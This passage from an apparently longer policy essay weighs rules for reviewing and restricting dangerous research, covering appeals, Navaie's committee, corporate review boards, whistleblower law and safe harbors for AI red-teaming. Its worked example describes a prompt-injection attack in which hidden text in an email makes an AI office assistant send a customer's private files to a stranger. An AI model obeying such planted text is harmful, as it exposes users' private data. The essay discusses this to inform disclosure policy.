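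Timnit Gebru got much less from Google, which would not say who had objected to her paper. But IBBIS considers the reply to its own refusal, so the reply is not an independent appeal. Alexanian and Diggans both co-wrote the study, and Microsoft, which led it, pays for the access system. A scientist who suspects that the detection figures are wrong therefore has to request the data from an organization with a stake in them. The confidentiality agreement could then limit what the scientist publishes. IBBIS may treat critics fairly, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it didn't.

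The committee can also approve someone who will misuse the data. A scientist at a respected university may work secretly for a weapons program, and once someone has copied the data, IBBIS can't get it back. Confidentiality agreements deter people who have a career to lose more than people who plan to commit a crime.

These checks would be harder to run for a whole field than for one study. Carter, in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, proposes controlled access to AI models used in biology. In February 2026 Doni Bloomfield and colleagues suggested a similar system for biological data, with stricter controls on more dangerous data. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) supports both ideas but warns that such a system might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, when laboratories needed to know quickly which mutations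 helped it enter cells or escape antibodies. A two-week wait for approval is tolerable for a study of old toxins but could do harm during an epidemic.

### Announcing only that a result exists

Researchers sometimes publish only enough to show that they have found something. In *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, published after the Megamos injunction, Verdult, Garcia and Ege included a cryptographic hash of the barred paper, a short code computed from its file. The hash revealed nothing about the flaw, but anyone who later obtained the original paper could recompute it and confirm that the three had written the paper before publishing the hash. It can't confirm the 2015 version, which omits a sentence, because changing even one character changes the hash.

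A hash proves that a document existed but doesn't show that its contents are true. Google's zero-knowledge proof in 2026 let other people verify that the secret quantum circuits worked. This kind of proof works well for a mathematical result that a computer can check, but it can't show that a laboratory made a more contagious virus.

An announcement without proof is easy to abuse. A company could exaggerate a discovery to attract investors or persuade a government to restrict its rivals. Even an honest announcement can move markets, as the fall in bitcoin's price in December 2026 showed, so anyone who knows about it in advance could profit. Other scientists may waste months looking for a result that someone already has.

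In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing flaws within about a week of reporting them. It names the product, its maker and the date the deadline expires, but withholds the details until later. This lets companies that use the flawed software in their own products prepare to pass on the fix. Attackers also learn which product to examine, which is a larger risk now that AI agents can search for flaws cheaply.

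## Which rules keep a review from being abused?

A reviewer who can delay a paper or remove its method can abuse that power almost as easily as one who can block the paper, so partial release needs rules too. The table lists nine choices that anyone setting up a review must make, with a rule for each that would make abuse harder.

| Choice | Rule that limits abuse | Error it reduces | Effect on the other error |
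|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | A short list of dangerous things a reader could do with the paper | Wrongful blocks | More missed dangers outside the list |
| Who decides | A panel that includes an outsider with no stake in the result | Both, if the outsider knows the subject | None |
| Who bears the burden of proof | Whoever wants the restriction | Wrongful blocks | More missed dangers when evidence is thin |
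| How long review may take | A fixed limit | Wrongful blocks by delay | More missed dangers if reviewers rush |
| What happens when time runs out | The author may publish | Wrongful blocks by delay | More missed dangers, perhaps many |
| Whether reviewers record reasons | They write them down and show the author | Wrongful blocks | Little, unless the reasons leak |
| Who hears appeals | People who took no part in the first decision | Wrongful blocks | More missed dangers if only authors can appeal |
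| When a restriction expires | On a set date, unless someone renews it | Blocks that outlast the danger | More missed dangers if the date comes too early |
| Who audits refusals | An outsider who picks them at random | Wrongful blocks | Little, unless reviewers become afraid to refuse |

Most of these rules protect authors but make a review more likely to miss dangers. The outsider and the written reasons add the least risk of this, because they can improve a decision without favoring either result.

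### Making the rules work

The trigger for a review should describe what someone could do with the paper, whereas Google's list of sensitive topics named subjects. If the list names abilities, such as breaking into software that people use, a reviewer has no excuse to stop a study of job losses. Narrow categories also make flags more accurate. But no list can include a danger that nobody has thought of, so a panel could also review an unlisted paper if two members ask and give a reason.

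An outsider on the panel helps only if the company can't pick someone friendly or punish them for being critical. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that AI auditors disclose their financial ties and wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also recommend standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Replacing reviewers regularly would also help, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that each new reviewer has to learn the company's systems.

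Outsiders also need their own resources. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, data or access to models never became more than partly independent. Similarly, a reviewer who needs a company's free credits for other work has a reason not to upset it.

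When nobody knows enough to judge the risk, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. An author can almost never prove that no one will misuse a method, so requiring that proof will block almost anything reviewers find worrying. Reviewers should normally have to show who could use the paper and for what. If the paper might help someone start an epidemic, a plausible route to harm should be enough, because even a small chance of an epidemic can justify blocking publication.

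Reviewers should write down their reasons before the author replies, so that a company can't first object to a paper to protect its reputation and later cite safety instead. Authors can appeal a refusal, but usually nobody can appeal an approval, so each extra round of appeals lets more papers through, including dangerous ones. A reviewer who voted against publication should be able to appeal an approval on the same terms as an author.

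An expiry date does little if officials can keep renewing the restriction, as they can with patent secrecy orders. Renewal should require fresh reasons and the agreement of someone who did not approve the original restriction. Auditors should not wait for complaints, since authors who fear for their jobs won't make any. They should also look at papers that authors withdrew, because a reviewer can block a paper by asking for changes until the authors give up.

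### Navaie's committee

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) combines many of these rules in one procedure for researchers who make a claim about AI safety but want to withhold some of the material behind it, such as code, prompts or model weights. Navaie worries that without such a procedure, "infohazard" (information hazard) could become a cover for selective secrecy.

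A committee decides on each restriction. Its members include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study, and at least one outside expert. If the knowledge is proprietary, a company may use its own safety team instead of the outside expert. But it still needs a named outside reviewer if the study claims to reduce a catastrophic risk or will be used to justify releasing a model. When the study will be used to justify a release, the committee must also be a permanent body that keeps minutes.

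The committee has to put five things in writing:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how likely the harm is and how bad it would be
3. whether cuts or controlled access could reduce the risk
4. how much the researchers will release
5. a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction.

The absence of any of these is a reason to refuse the restriction, so whoever wants secrecy bears the burden of proof. The researchers can release everything, remove the dangerous details, share those details only with vetted outsiders, or delay release. Whatever they choose, a public log records the type of material withheld, the level of release, the date the decision will be reconsidered, and the names of the members who signed.

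Anyone can challenge a restriction, its continuation past its date, or the choice of committee members. A new committee then hears the case, and at least half its members must have taken no part in the first decision. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds. If two members of a five-person committee voted for the restriction the first time and do so again, they need only one of the three newcomers to form a majority. If each newcomer is equally likely to vote either way, the restriction survives 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% if all five members were newcomers.

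The procedure also sets no deadline for the first decision or the appeal. The committee meets only when someone proposes a restriction, so it does nothing about a dangerous paper that its authors want to release in full. Navaie proposes random audits of papers that conferences have accepted and projects that funders have supported, but an auditor would not see a paper that a company had refused to submit.

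Nobody has yet tested the committee. Navaie tested a related scoring system, which rates how well safety papers document and check their claims, on eight well-known papers. A second person scored three of them and gave the same score 83% of the time. This suggests people can apply the scoring system fairly consistently, but the test didn't measure whether a committee would make good decisions about secrecy. A trial with a conference, funder or laboratory is the last of four planned stages. Navaie expects companies to hesitate, because a company that adopts the rules on its own takes on burdens that its competitors avoid. He suggests that conferences could require everyone to follow the rules.

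### Review boards inside companies

Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2023 that each leading AI company set up a "catastrophic risk review board". It would have at least one member from each of the company's technical safety, governance and security teams. Researchers would consult it early in a project, and again before publishing a paper or sharing a model.

The board would first read the abstract and skim the paper, exempting most papers at that point. Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten decisions, presumably per year, to need a full review. They suggested a limit of about two weeks. The board could recommend publication, refusal or cuts, and each company would decide whether the recommendations were binding.

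Researchers would also fill in a questionnaire about misuse, effects on competition between AI companies, and alternatives to full release. Checklists have reduced deaths in surgery, partly by keeping people from overlooking obvious points. But Wasil and colleagues warn that researchers might treat the questionnaire as a formality or use it to justify what they had already decided.

This board would catch some dangers that Navaie's committee would never see, because it would look at papers nobody has proposed to restrict. But it would give authors much less protection, since all its members could be employees and it would weigh "catastrophic risks and corporate interests" together. A refusal could rest on either, and the author might not know which. Wasil and colleagues also recognize that managers eager to publish might retaliate against a member who objected. A board could at least report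 its judgement on safety first and leave executives to add any commercial objection under their own names.

The proposal for a private repository of unpublished findings would instead keep a paper with a dangerous finding private by default until another team published something similar, or until a set time passed and the authors chose to release it. Waiting for another team to publish makes sense for a method that others are likely to discover, because secrecy achieves little once they have published it. It works badly for a finding that depends on a company's internal data, since no other team can reproduce it. Authors could ask for an exemption, but they would have to show that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks.

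No company is publicly known to have adopted the whole proposal. DeepMind already had a review committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects and papers, yet its scientists later complained of long delays for commercial reasons. We don't know what part the committee played in those delays, but it evidently didn't prevent them.

### Whistleblowers

A company's internal rules are only promises, so employees also need a safe way to report when the company breaks them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, put nearly $2 million in shares at risk by refusing to promise never to criticize the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch say in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little help.

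California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives AI workers some protection. Employers can't enforce contracts that stop employees from reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law to the authorities, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. *SB 53* lets employees who win a case recover their legal fees.

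*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law and AI, describes large gaps in the protection. Any employee can report a violation of the law, but only those who deal with critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, although AI companies often use them to test models. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue for damages. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

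Most of the suppression described so far would not meet these conditions. A study of job losses or of bias in a search engine does not concern catastrophic risk, and a company is usually free not to publish it. SB 53 is more useful if the unpublished study shows that a company has lied about catastrophic risks, because the law forbids materially false statements about them and any employee can report one. It also requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a company included its rules for reviewing dangerous papers in its framework, breaking them could become a violation that employees could safely report.

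Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and would set no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026 Grassley and another senator proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill with nearly the same rules, extended to cover contractors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, also has a section on whistleblowers. All three were still proposals in August.

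The European Union protects more people. Its whistleblowing directive covers contractors, job applicants and former workers, and sometimes allows them to go public, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has explicitly covered violations of the AI Act. A worker can report a violation to the EU's AI Office, which should say what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. But the AI Act doesn't require companies to publish research, so suppressing a paper would seldom violate it.

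### A safe harbor for outside testers

Researchers outside a company don't need its approval to publish, but they often need an account to test its models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that companies' terms of service prohibited much of this testing. It reported that researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, for example, repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator copied existing work. Other researchers may avoid such testing or withhold their findings, which has the same effect as wrongly blocking a paper.

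Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed rules such as reporting flaws privately first. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. A company could not use possible harm to its own interests as a reason to limit research. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so researchers' protection depended on the companies they criticized.

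The legal promise would help criminals very little, because it would cover only people who followed the rules. The technical promise carries more risk, since a criminal could pose as a researcher to keep an account open. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that universities and nonprofits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of their accounts. This would also stop companies from favoring friendly researchers, unless the companies chose only friendly universities to do the approving.

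The proposal had some influence. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to some model safety research after seeing an early draft, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter of support, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered outside testers comprehensive protection.

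HackerOne (2026), which runs programs that reward people for finding security flaws, announced a standard safe harbor for AI research in January of that year. Companies that join promise not to sue good-faith testers and to support them if someone else sues. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that joining is voluntary. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer says the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

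These safe harbors protect people who study how an AI model behaves. They would not help a cryptographer who wanted to use Claude to study a cipher, because the model is then only a tool.

### The same paper under two reviews

Suppose a researcher works for a company that sells an AI office assistant. She finds that hidden text in an email can make the assistant send a customer's private files to a stranger. The same trick works on two rivals' products. Her paper includes the text of the attack and a table showing that it works best on her own company's assistant. Each company needs 78 days to fix the flaw, and criminals discover it independently on 1 May.

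| Date in 2027 | Badly designed review | Well-designed review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | She submits the paper under a rule against "harmful or sensitive" research | She submits it under a rule about working attacks on products in use |
| 3 March | The company starts fixing its own assistant and tells nobody else | The company warns both rivals, and all three start on a fix |
| 15 March | The product's managers are still discussing the paper | A panel cuts the attack text and the table, and gives written reasons |
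| 18 March | She asks for news and gets no answer | She appeals to get the table back |
| 1 April | The managers refuse the paper on "safety grounds" | A new panel restores the table, because it wouldn't help an attacker |
| 20 May | The company finishes its own fix | All three makers finish their fixes |
| 1 June | The paper remains secret | She publishes it without the attack text |
| 1 July | The rivals learn of the attack from victims | Other researchers are already using her results |
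| 17 September | The rivals finish their fixes | No change |
| 1 December | The refusal has no end date | The restriction on the attack text expires, and she releases it |

Criminals can use the attack against the rivals' customers for 139 days under the bad review and 19 days under the good one. Most of the difference comes from the private warning, which the company could have given without publishing the paper.

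Even in the good review, the first panel wrongly cuts the table, but the researcher can get this corrected within two weeks. If the second panel had missed its deadline, she could have published the table anyway. An auditor who later found that the first panel often removed unfavorable tables could ask the company's board to replace the panel's members.

Under the bad review, she can't appeal and doesn't know who objected. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect her if she went to the state's attorney general, unless the company had broken a law or the theft threatened more than $1 billion in damage. She could resign, but the company might still claim that the results were confidential.

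### When the rules themselves are dangerous

This example is easy because a fix exists and the panel can remove the dangerous part. A public log causes little trouble here, but it can reveal a secret when the most important clue is that a method exists. Navaie argues that researchers can publish the basic reason for a restriction without defeating it. But codebreakers who read the entry "attack on elliptic-curve cryptography withheld" would know where to look. Even the names of the committee members could reveal the subject if most members were specialists in it.

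A company could instead give the full entry to an outside auditor and publish only a hash of it, which would later prove that nobody had rewritten the reasons. It could also publish the total number of restrictions every six months. Outsiders couldn't then challenge a restriction they didn't know about, so the author's right to appeal and the auditor's independence would matter even more.

Independent experts can be hard to find for the most dangerous papers. If the work is classified, the government controls who can review it, because it decides who gets a clearance. If the work isn't classified, the few people who understand it may work for competitors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest showing sensitive material to only part of an auditing team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. That protects the secret, but a reviewer who works for a competitor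 would still have a conflict of interest.

When nobody neutral is available, a panel could consult two experts with opposite interests, such as one who sells the affected product and one who sells a replacement. If both say an attack works, their agreement is more convincing than either opinion alone. They should answer only that technical question and leave the decision about publication to people with no product to sell. However, each additional expert could leak the method or use it.

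The hardest choice is whether to publish or block a paper when reviewers miss their deadline. In the earlier invented example, the narrow review covers 2,000 papers, 90 of them dangerous. If reviewers are late on 10% of the papers, and lateness is unrelated to danger, the late papers include 9 dangerous and 191 harmless ones. Automatic publication releases the 9 dangerous papers, while automatic blocking holds back the 191 harmless ones. Publishing is better only if a missed danger does less than about 21 times as much harm as a wrongful block. Dangerous papers are probably harder to judge and more often late, which makes automatic publication riskier.

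However, a reviewer who can block a paper by doing nothing has little reason to finish on time. Suppose a rule to publish cuts the share of late papers from 10% to 1%, and reviewers judge the rest as accurately as before. Of the same 200 papers, they would then miss about 2.5 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 9 harmless ones. The rule to publish would now be better as long as a missed danger did less than about 72 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

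That rule is good for most papers, but not for one that could help start an epidemic, where the harm could be thousands of times greater and irreversible. For a short list of such dangers, a paper whose review misses its deadline should go to a second panel and stay restricted until that panel decides. The second panel needs a deadline too. If it also runs late, the dangerous method should stay secret, but the author should be free to publish everything else.
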